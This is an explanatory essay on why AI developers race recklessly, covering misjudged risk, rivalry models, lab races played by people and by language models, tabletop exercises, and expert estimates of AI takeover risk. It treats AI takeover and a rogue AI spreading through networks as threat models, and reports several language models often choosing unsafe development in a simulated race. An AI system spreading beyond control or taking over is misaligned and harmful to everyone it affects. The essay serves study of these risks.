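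These models assume that developers know the odds, so they can't show that real developers do. The same behaviour can also come from a mistake, as in the earlier example of a single actor's choice. In the case of two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with a μ of 1, teams that judge the danger correctly and have an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5. Teams with an enmity of 0.5 take every precaution if they judge the danger correctly, but they choose a safety level of 0.5 if they think the danger is two-thirds of its true size. The mistaken teams and the teams with an enmity of 1 therefore run the same 50 percent risk and behave identically in the race.

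The models also assume that players work out their best strategy and follow it. People may not, so researchers have turned such races into laboratory games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats one of these games with language models as the players.

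## Models in which actors misjudge the risk or each other

Real developers, unlike the players in the models so far, have to estimate how dangerous haste is, and their estimates differ. Honest errors can cause recklessness even among actors who aren't rivals, and a little rivalry makes the same errors much more dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers could each launch the same AI system. They aren't competing, they want what is best for everyone, and they agree that the benefits would justify a takeover risk of up to 25 percent. The true risk is 40 percent, so nobody should launch. Each developer estimates the risk independently, and the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

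A developer launches by mistake if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too low, which has a 16 percent chance of happening. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 0.58.

The chance that at least one developer launches is 29 percent with two developers and 82 percent with ten. As the number of developers grows, the average risk estimate stays close to 40 percent, but the lowest estimate falls further below the true risk. With five developers, the lowest estimate is typically about 23 percent, which is low enough for the developer who made it to launch.

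Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula for the chance that somebody acts. Each of N people could take an action whose true value is V, and each acts if their own estimate of V is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an estimate exceeds the truth by less than x, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased on average, so the recklessness comes entirely from letting the most optimistic person decide.

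One of their historical examples is the Australian landowner Thomas Austin, who released a few imported rabbits in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits later devastated large areas of farmland.

The formula assumes that people make their errors independently. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably correlated. If half of the variance in the estimates comes from errors they all share, the chance of a launch in the example falls from 58 percent to about 41 percent. If they share every error, the chance is 16 percent regardless of the number of developers.

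Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If all five developers had to sign a joint limit, and each would refuse if it estimated the risk at below 25 percent, the same arithmetic gives a 58 percent chance that at least one would refuse.

People who know about the curse can correct for it. A developer about to go ahead alone can ask how dangerous the system probably is, given that everyone else has looked at it and held back. Sensible bidders at auctions reason the same way. They offer less than they think an item is worth because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when the true values of possible actions vary as much as people's errors in judging them. If two people are able to act, each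 should do so only if they estimate the action's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

This correction works much less well in a race. It relies on reading other people's restraint as a sign that they think the action is harmful, and their going ahead as a sign that they don't. But a racing developer may launch a system that it considers very dangerous, so its rivals learn little about its risk estimate from its speed. The correction also assumes that everyone is aiming at the common good, but a developer that badly wants to win has another reason to act.

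### Why underestimating the risk makes weak rivalries dangerous

The decision formula introduced earlier shows how error and rivalry combine. Keep the other numbers of its worked example, but let p be the actor's estimate of the risk from haste, which it applies both to its own system and to its rival's. Going fast then looks better than going carefully whenever

(1 − p)(0.3 + 0.4e) > 0.285,

where e is enmity. Solving for e gives the level of enmity above which the actor goes fast.

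| Believed risk of haste | The actor goes fast if enmity is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 (accurate) | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| above 0.59 | no enmity is enough |

Among actors that know the true risk, only serious enemies go fast. But an actor that believes the risk is 10 percent goes fast even if losing seems only a twenty-fifth as bad as a takeover. Two companies that are only competing for the same customers might be that hostile to each other.

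The estimates don't have to be too low on average for this to happen. Suppose that two rivals each estimate the risk of haste with the same unbiased errors as the five developers above. If both knew the truth, they would both be careful at any enmity below 0.44. With these errors, the chance that at least one of them goes fast is 2 percent when enmity is zero, 29 percent when it is 0.2 and 70 percent when it is 0.4. (Above 0.44 the errors can help, because an actor that overestimates the risk may hold back when an accurate one would not.)

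A similar pattern appears in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model described earlier in which two firms can slow down and speed up. It divides the possible levels of danger into three ranges. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. In the middle range, the firms may settle into either. When the danger is high, only joint restraint is an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to it out of self-interest, without a government or a treaty.

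The firms in that model know how great the danger is. But firms act on what they believe, so two firms that thought the danger was in the low range when it was in the high range would race. They would also have no reason to suspect a mistake, since racing is sensible when the danger is low.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that mild rivals can be very sensitive to the size of the risk. It models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If a full-strength deployment has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back until the laggard catches up or the leader masters the technology. If the chance is below about 17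 percent, both always deploy at full strength.

Making the technology safer can therefore make the race more dangerous. Under the model's rules, the race has about a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster when each full-strength deployment carries a 21 percent risk. When that risk falls to 16 percent, the chance of disaster rises to about 17 percent, because the states take a gamble that they avoid at the higher risk. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

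The states in this example know the risk. Falsely believing that it had fallen would do more damage than a real fall. If the risk of each deployment were still 21 percent but both states thought it was 16 percent, they would deploy as boldly as if it really were 16 percent, and the chance of disaster would be about 22 percent. More hostile states deploy at full strength even at higher risks, so the same mistake would change their behaviour less, and here too misjudgment matters most when the rivalry is mild.

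### Each side thinks it is the safer developer

So far the actor has applied the same risk estimate to both systems, but developers often think their own system is safer. Suppose the actor in the worked example correctly puts its rival's takeover risk at 40 percent but believes its own is only 10 percent. It now goes fast even with no enmity, because going fast seems to be worth 0.81 and going carefully 0.705. Any estimate of its own risk below 25 percent would lead it to do the same. The actor would accept a safe win by its rival, but it thinks the rival's system is more likely to take over than its own.

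Tan builds this belief into the pre-emption game described earlier and calls the result the Saviour's Trap. The cost of a catastrophe, which cancels out of each player's decision in the basic game, no longer does so if a player thinks that its own system is safer. Suppose it believes that its own system is safe with probability s₁ and its rival's with probability s₂. If the winner takes the whole prize, the advantage of deploying first is

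s₁V − I + D(s₁ − s₂),

where V is the prize, I is the cost of deployment and D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium.

In the earlier example, the deployment cost is 10, the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and the player's own system has an even chance of being safe. If the player believes its rival's system has only a 40 percent chance of being safe, the saviour premium is 10. This equals the deployment cost, so the player would rather deploy first even if there were no prize. If the loss were 1,000, a difference of one percentage point between the two chances would produce the same premium.

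Once each side distrusts the other's system, the prospect of a worse catastrophe speeds up the race. Tan notes that the players most worried about catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry. Warnings that stress how terrible a takeover would be could backfire with such developers. They need evidence that their own system is as dangerous as the one they fear.

Both players can believe that they are the safer one, though at most one of them can be right. This can happen even without bias. If two systems are equally safe, and each developer compares them with unbiased and independent errors, each will judge its own system to be safer half the time, and both will do so a quarter of the time. Pride in their own work would raise these figures.

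Tan describes the trap as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the two work differently. In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the curse, an action has the same value whoever takes it, and the danger grows with the number of people who could take it. In the trap, the value depends on who acts, and two players are enough for the problem to arise. Deferring to others is a remedy for the curse, but it holds little appeal for a developer that thinks its rival is about to release an unsafe system.

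Tan cites the public reasoning of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as real examples of the trap. Altman's case is a loose fit because his argument, as Tan reports it, is that AI led by the democratic United States is the only protection against authoritarian alternatives. That argument concerns what a rival would do with a system that works, which is a matter of enmity. Tan also takes the players' beliefs as given, and grants that they could reflect real differences in how much each spends on safety. A developer that really is safer is not mistaken to prefer deploying before its rival, though both would still do better if neither hurried.

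Several years earlier Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described much the same dilemma and called it the "deployment problem". A company close to building very powerful AI might cause a global disaster by rushing, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful company may deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners.

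Karnofsky assumes that some actors will be careless, and asks how the cautious ones could contain them. If that is right, a cautious company that hurries may be neither mistaken nor hostile. But in one of Karnofsky's scenarios, neither of the two companies is careless. Both would love to go slowly, but each hurries because it expects the other to be less careful. Each also fears losing if the other's AI turns out to be safe, so distrust and enmity both lead them to hurry. Karnofsky suggests that such companies might strike a deal or even merge.

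Karnofsky also hopes that demonstrations of danger would persuade many actors to slow down. In the decision formula, an actor becomes more cautious if the evidence equally raises its estimates of the danger from its own system and its rival's, but it hurries if the evidence raises only its estimate for the rival's.

### Can one cause be the main driver?

The worked example suggests that, for a single actor, there may be no answer to the common question of whether misjudgment or rivalry is the main driver of reckless development. Suppose an actor with an enmity of 0.2 puts the risk of haste at 10 percent for both systems, and so goes fast. It would go carefully if it learned that the true risk is 40 percent. It would also go carefully if it kept its mistaken belief but lost its enmity. By this test, the error and the enmity each account for all of its recklessness, and dividing the responsibility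 equally between them would be arbitrary.

The test gives a clear result for other actors. The table compares four actors that all go fast at first. The true risk of haste is 40 percent for each, but each estimates its own risk at 10 percent.

| Believed risk of the rival's system | Enmity | After correcting the belief only | After removing the enmity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | careful | careful |
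| 0.1 | 1 | fast | careful |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | careful | fast |
| 0.4 | 1 | fast | fast |

The actor in the second row considers losing as bad as a takeover, so learning the true risk would not stop it. It would stop only if the enmity ended. The third actor trusts its own system but not its rival's, as in the Saviour's Trap. It would become careful if it judged its own system correctly, but not if it became friendlier. In the last row, either cause alone is enough to make the actor reckless, so an intervention that fully removed one would appear to have failed.

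A company that carries on after learning that its systems are more dangerous than it thought may be like the actor in the last row, which slows down only with both corrections. So continuing does not show that the company's earlier misjudgment was harmless. If the company does slow down, rivalry may still have been necessary for its earlier haste, as in the first row.

All four actors would proceed carefully if they had no rival. Lowering enmity by making the loser's position more comfortable helps only the first two, but an enforceable agreement that restrains both sides could help the other two as well.

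We can often say which cause would be easier to fix even when we can't say which contributed more. The first actor becomes careful once it estimates the risk at more than 25 percent, which means correcting half of its error. Reducing enmity to the same effect would mean cutting it from 0.2 to below 0.04, or by about four-fifths. Other numbers could give a different answer.

"Main driver" makes more sense for a whole industry. In principle, one could count how many developers would slow down if they knew the true risk, and how many would slow down if losing mattered less to them. The two counts could overlap, and they need not add up to the total. Making them would also require knowing what each developer believes about its own system and its rivals' systems, and how bad it thinks losing would be.

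### Misjudging the rival

An actor can understand the technology correctly and still misjudge its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that know exactly how the danger grows as the technology advances. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Stopping is permanent, and a firm that has stopped can still suffer a disaster caused by the other.

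If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both eventually stop. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop and that it could gain by continuing a little longer. Two rational firms can therefore act rather like one that is persistently mistaken, which is another reason not to infer error from behaviour alone.

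Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. They also add a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops alone against a crazy rival gives up its profits while the danger keeps growing. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, as it certainly will. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race for ever. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. So two firms that would both be willing to stop can destroy themselves because each doubts the other, even though neither underestimates the danger.

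Faster news of a rival's decision doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, a firm that expects to hear quickly loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. Both firms may then wait, so an arrangement in which both stop immediately can't be sustained. If news travels faster still, each firm can expect its rival to respond quickly when it stops, and it becomes possible again for both to stop immediately.

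Actors also misjudge how far ahead their rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race was often most dangerous when every team's capability was public. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model, so the team with the higher score is more likely to win but can still lose. The race is still at least as safe when teams know no one's capability, including their own, as when each team knows only its own. But making capabilities public is now safer than each team knowing only its own, unless small leads are very likely to decide the race.

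Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard, while those who learn that they are close cut corners to get ahead. Luck weakens the second effect, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public is safer than not doing so as long as a lead worth a tenth of full precautions wins less than about 65 percent of the time. Publishing who is ahead is therefore riskiest when the contest is close and a small lead would decide it.

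Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm from private knowledge. The Soviet Union boasted of its missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States thought it was behind and built rapidly. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

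Uncertainty about the technology itself can also encourage restraint. Roussel and colleagues model two states choosing between a race and a pause. In their model, states that are sure superintelligence is within reach have stronger reasons to race. They find that moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing.

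Inspections could correct mistakes about a rival's progress, but Tan expects their effect to change as the race goes on. While a rival is far from being able to deploy, proof of that would let the leader slow down and work on safety. Near the end of the race, proof that a rival is about to deploy could provoke the other side into releasing an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

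### How racing makes misjudgment worse

Errors can intensify a race, which can in turn lead to more errors. Rendall and colleagues, who warn that officials may tolerate more risk in a race, add that the unilateralist's curse may operate at the same time, because even actors who try to behave responsibly will disagree about what is safe. They do not quantify the combined effect, but the example of the five developers shows how strong it could be. If pressure from rivals raised the risk they would accept from 25 to 30 percent, the chance that at least one of them launched would rise from 58 to 77 percent, even though their risk estimates had not changed.

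Racing can also make developers' estimates of the risk less accurate. Rendall and colleagues expect it to promote secrecy, take time and money away from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Each of these would leave developers with less evidence about the danger. In the example of two rivals with an enmity of 0.2, if good testing kept the typical error in their estimates to 7.5 percentage points, the chance that at least one of them went fast would be about 5 percent. If a race cut back that testing and the typical error doubled to 15 points, the chance would be 29 percent. The extra haste would then put more pressure on testing.

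A race may begin with a misjudgment about a rival. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, and that much of the lobbying for the idea that China is racing comes from the American technology industry. They suspect that some who promote this idea believe it and that others may be exaggerating the threat. If the United States races because of this idea, China may feel compelled to race too, and the mistaken idea will then seem to have been correct.

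## Experiments and simulated races

In a laboratory race, experimenters can tell every player exactly how large the risk is. If players understand what they were told and are still reckless, they cannot be underestimating the risk.

### A race with a stated risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paid volunteers play a simulated AI race. Of the 471 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 finished. Each person played a company racing one rival for "technological supremacy". The game comes from *To regulate or not* (2019), an evolutionary model of competing AI developers.

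In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The two companies also divided 4 units of income in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company paid 1 unit for its precautions. Each company earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company with the most steps won 100 units, and tied companies got 50 each.

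The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a cap of 60 percent, a winner that had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk, but both players faced it if they tied.

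Players had to pass a test on these rules and could see their accumulated risk and both companies' progress throughout. They could still misjudge the rival's next move, but not the size of the risk or who was ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not run a version without a rival, so they could not measure directly how much recklessness the race added. But the payoffs imply that a lone company would do better by always playing Safe than by always playing Unsafe, under all three caps. It would keep all 4 units of income each round and be sure of the prize. Over nine rounds, always playing Safe would earn it 127 units. Always playing Unsafe would earn an average of 122 units with a cap of 10 percent, 54 with a cap of 60 percent and 14 with a cap of 90 percent. A careful, well-informed company would therefore choose Unsafe only because of its rival.

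People chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group. The table shows their choices from the second round on and what each player would earn on average if both always made the same choice.

| Cap on setback risk | Earnings if both always play Safe | Earnings if both always play Unsafe | People's choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
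| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

The players' general appetite for risk does not seem to explain this. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The stakes were small. The 100-unit prize was worth £2, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 payment. Someone who risks a couple of pounds to win a game might be much more careful with their own life, though a real developer would also have far more to gain from winning.

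### Did people play more safely when the risk was higher?

Comparing the groups gives a rough idea of how much it helps to correct a belief while the race goes on. If players who thought the cap was 10 percent learned that it was 60 percent, and then behaved like the 60 percent group, their share of Unsafe choices would fall from 64 to 56 percent. Learning that the cap was 90 percent instead of 60 would make no difference.

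Even the fall of eight percentage points is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only caps of 60 and 90 percent, and they added the 10 percent group after seeing how people played. About 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent cap. The fall was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the pairing of players.

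The payoffs help explain why the stated risk mattered so little. If a player must choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, and the rival always plays Safe, then Safe is worth 59 units, while Unsafe is worth 109 with a cap of 10 percent and 49 with a cap of 60 percent. Learning about the higher risk should therefore lead a player who trusts the rival to play Safe to do the same. But if the rival always plays Unsafe, Safe is worth only 5 units, less than Unsafe even with a cap of 90 percent, so a player who expects an Unsafe rival has no reason to switch to Safe at any of these risk levels.

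In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that unsafe development can spread in this way, as each company defends itself against the other. The link was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a model they had specified before collecting data. That model allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others, so some of the apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs.

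The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just played Unsafe, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

A player who is behind may also choose Unsafe out of caution, because the loser cannot suffer a setback. Suppose the cap is 90 percent and the rival always plays Unsafe. A player can choose Safe once, fall half a step behind and then play Unsafe for the rest of the race. That player loses but keeps about 17 units for certain, whereas matching the rival from the start earns 7 on average. Some players in the 90 percent group may have chosen Unsafe for this reason. An AI takeover, by contrast, would harm the losing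 developer as well.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, and three of Google's Gemini Flash models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

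The models also differed in how they responded to the stated risk. The figures in the table cover whole races, except those for people, which leave out the first round.

| Player | Unsafe with a 10% cap | Unsafe with a 60% cap | Unsafe with a 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
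| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the cap. It played Unsafe almost every time when the cap was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. So in the same race, accurate information about a higher risk could stop one player, slow another and have no effect on a third. An average across developers could hide such differences.

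People played in much more varied ways than any one model did. A computer program sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fit one of three.

A model that plays Unsafe about as often as people do may still follow quite different rules. When researchers tried to predict the next move from the state of the race, the rival's previous choice carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average rate of Unsafe play was almost the same as theirs. For Claude Sonnet 5 it carried 51 percent, though that model played Unsafe far less often than people did.

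A model may also fail to take the stated risk into account. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The seven models may well understand the game better, but they did not take the same test, so we cannot assume that their choices reflect the stated risk.

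The models were also very sensitive to instructions. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human developers, though the results would matter more directly if companies let such models make decisions about development.

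### Races with three to five models

The formal models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports results for larger races with two of the language models, but these results do not settle the question.

| Number of players | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
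| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the number of players grew. Each figure combines only thirty races, ten for each level of risk. The income from each choice also changes with the number of players, and the researchers did not run a matching two-player race. Raising the stated risk again had little effect. In five-player races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time with the lowest cap and 24 percent with the highest.

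When the prompt did not describe its executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in last place (33 percent of the time) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20 percent). But when the prompt described a bold executive, it played Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). This may be because playing Unsafe is how a company gets into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices.

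### Tabletop exercises with officials and experts

Participants in tabletop exercises talk through a fictional crisis and decide what to do. They can be people who know much more about AI or government than online volunteers do. They usually have to judge for themselves how dangerous the technology is, so their choices can reflect misjudged risk as well as rivalry.

In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent the governments of the United States and China, or developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. A group of academics has been refining the game since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the project's simulations support the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But the players are already in a race when the game begins, so it is better evidence of how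 a race might unfold than of whether real governments would start one.

In a typical two-hour session of the RAND Corporation's Day After AGI exercises, ten to sixteen people act as senior US national security officials and advise the president on a crisis. RAND's Girven counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and says the exercises are meant to prepare for crises, not predict them.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario closest to a development race. Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

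Participants who played down threats to humanity relative to the threat of falling behind China favoured speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. This split does not separate misjudged risk from racing, although it looks like evidence that beliefs about risk drive choices. A participant could rank the danger to humanity below the danger from China because an AI takeover seemed unlikely, or because a Chinese victory seemed almost as bad. To tell these reasons apart, the organisers would need each participant's estimate of takeover risk and a separate rating of how bad it would be for China to win safely.

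Participants who thought that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action, even though that would mean bypassing normal government procedures. They had to judge a company's claims about its own technology, and wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether such an advantage would last. An official who overestimates the advantage could therefore race recklessly even if they judged the danger accurately.

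Another scenario suggests when rivals might cooperate. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four sessions with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Participants said that if China was responsible, the attack would be an act of war and call for a forceful response. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need to work quickly with China to lock down computer networks and stop the AI from spreading.

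The participants were ready to set rivalry aside if AI itself was clearly the threat. But by then the disaster had begun, and they were deciding how to contain a dangerous system, not whether to build one. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not show whether China would have cooperated. Officials may also be more willing to recommend cooperation in a two-hour role-play than in a real crisis.

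### An experiment to separate the two causes

None of these studies varies both rivalry and the accuracy of people's information about the risk. A modified version of Fernández Domingos and Han's game could vary both. The experimenters would assign pairs of players to four groups, and the true cap would be 60 percent for everyone.

The experimenters would vary rivalry by letting the winner take the whole prize in half the pairs, as in the original game. In the other half, each player would receive 50 units regardless of who was ahead, and each would face the setback risk from their own choices. The experimenters would vary information by telling half the pairs the true cap. The others would see results from safety tests that miss five out of six setbacks, without learning how many the tests miss. Players who took those results at face value would think the cap was 10 percent.

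The table shows what always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe would seem to be worth to a player in each group.

| Prize | Believed cap | If the rival always plays Safe | If the rival always plays Unsafe | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 60% (accurate) | Safe 59, Unsafe 29 | Safe 55, Unsafe 27 | Safe |
| Shared | 10% (too low) | Safe 59, Unsafe 64 | Safe 55, Unsafe 61 | Unsafe |
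| Winner takes all | 60% (accurate) | Safe 59, Unsafe 49 | Safe 5, Unsafe 27 | Same as the rival |
| Winner takes all | 10% (too low) | Safe 59, Unsafe 109 | Safe 5, Unsafe 61 | Unsafe |

Misjudged risk alone makes Unsafe the better choice in the second row. In the third row, the race is enough to make it the better choice if the player expects the rival to choose Unsafe. The experimenters should also pay players for accurate estimates of the cap, because some players would suspect the tests were unreliable.

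Before a second race, the experimenters would tell everyone the true cap. They could then measure how far Unsafe play fell among the players who had been misinformed, and whether it fell less when the winner took the whole prize. This would show the effect of correcting a belief with and without a race, even if nobody could say exactly how much each cause contributed to the original recklessness. In a further version, a setback could wipe out both players' earnings, as an AI takeover would, so that losing the race would no longer protect a player from the setback.

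The experiment would need many more people than the original. Suppose accurate information reduced Unsafe play by eight percentage points more when players shared the prize than when the winner took it all. If people's play varied as much as in the original, an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 280 people in each group, or more than 1,100 in all. The number needed would probably be higher, because two players in the same race influence each other.

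## Surveys and outside checks of how developers estimate the risk

The experimenters in a laboratory race set the risk themselves, so they can tell when a player has misjudged it, but nobody knows the true risk of an AI takeover. Weather forecasters can check their 30 percent forecasts because they make thousands of them and can count how often it rains. A takeover could happen only once, and until it does, even an estimate of zero risk will match what has happened so far.

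Each new generation of AI that causes no disaster is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose one person estimates a 1 percent risk of takeover per generation and another estimates 20 percent. A generation without a takeover should shift an observer's odds toward the first estimate by a factor of only 1.24. It would take eleven such generations to shift the odds by a factor of ten, and the twelfth might be so much more capable that the earlier ones would be little evidence of its safety.

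*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom), the usual name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People also disagree about whether "doom" means extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilization.

We don't know the true risk, but we can compare a developer's estimate with those of other informed people. If low estimates come mainly from people who know little about the subject or who profit from building AI, we have some reason to distrust those estimates. Outsiders can also check whether a developer's argument supports its conclusion.

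The first comparison shows that at least one estimate is badly wrong. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0 percent (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Whatever figure the evidence supports, either LeCun or Yudkowsky must be off by at least about 50 points, though their disagreement alone doesn't show which.

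### What researchers and forecasters estimate

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. It collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those it contacted. One question asked them to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes. The median respondent gave 5 percent to the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

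AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports a median of 5 percent for three versions of the question and 10 percent for a fourth. The fourth version, the closest to takeover risk, asked about extinction or a similar disaster caused by people's inability to control AI. Its higher median is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and should be less likely than the disaster in general. Different people answered the different versions, and many of them probably picked round numbers, so a gap between 5 and 10 percent in surveys like this one means little.

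Some people expect researchers to become more worried. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market on the next survey in the series, has shown a 69 percent chance that the median estimate will rise above 5 percent.

More recent figures come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what they said between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical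 tasks. The published summary gives these medians for the experts, without sample sizes or response rates:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts thus estimate a fivefold higher risk for this century if they assume rapid progress. Two people who seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is may instead disagree about how soon it will become powerful. A company leader who expects rapid progress should therefore have a higher estimate than a researcher who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

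These figures are still not estimates of takeover risk. Terrorists could use AI to kill a tenth of humanity without any AI system taking control, and a takeover need not kill that many people. Some forecasters also gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to force governments to impose rules in time. A developer that was reassured by such a forecast and resisted those rules would be misreading it, because the low figure depends on governments imposing them.

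The institute also asked about smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The outcomes will eventually give forecasters something closer to a track record, although skill at predicting accidents may not carry over to predicting a takeover.

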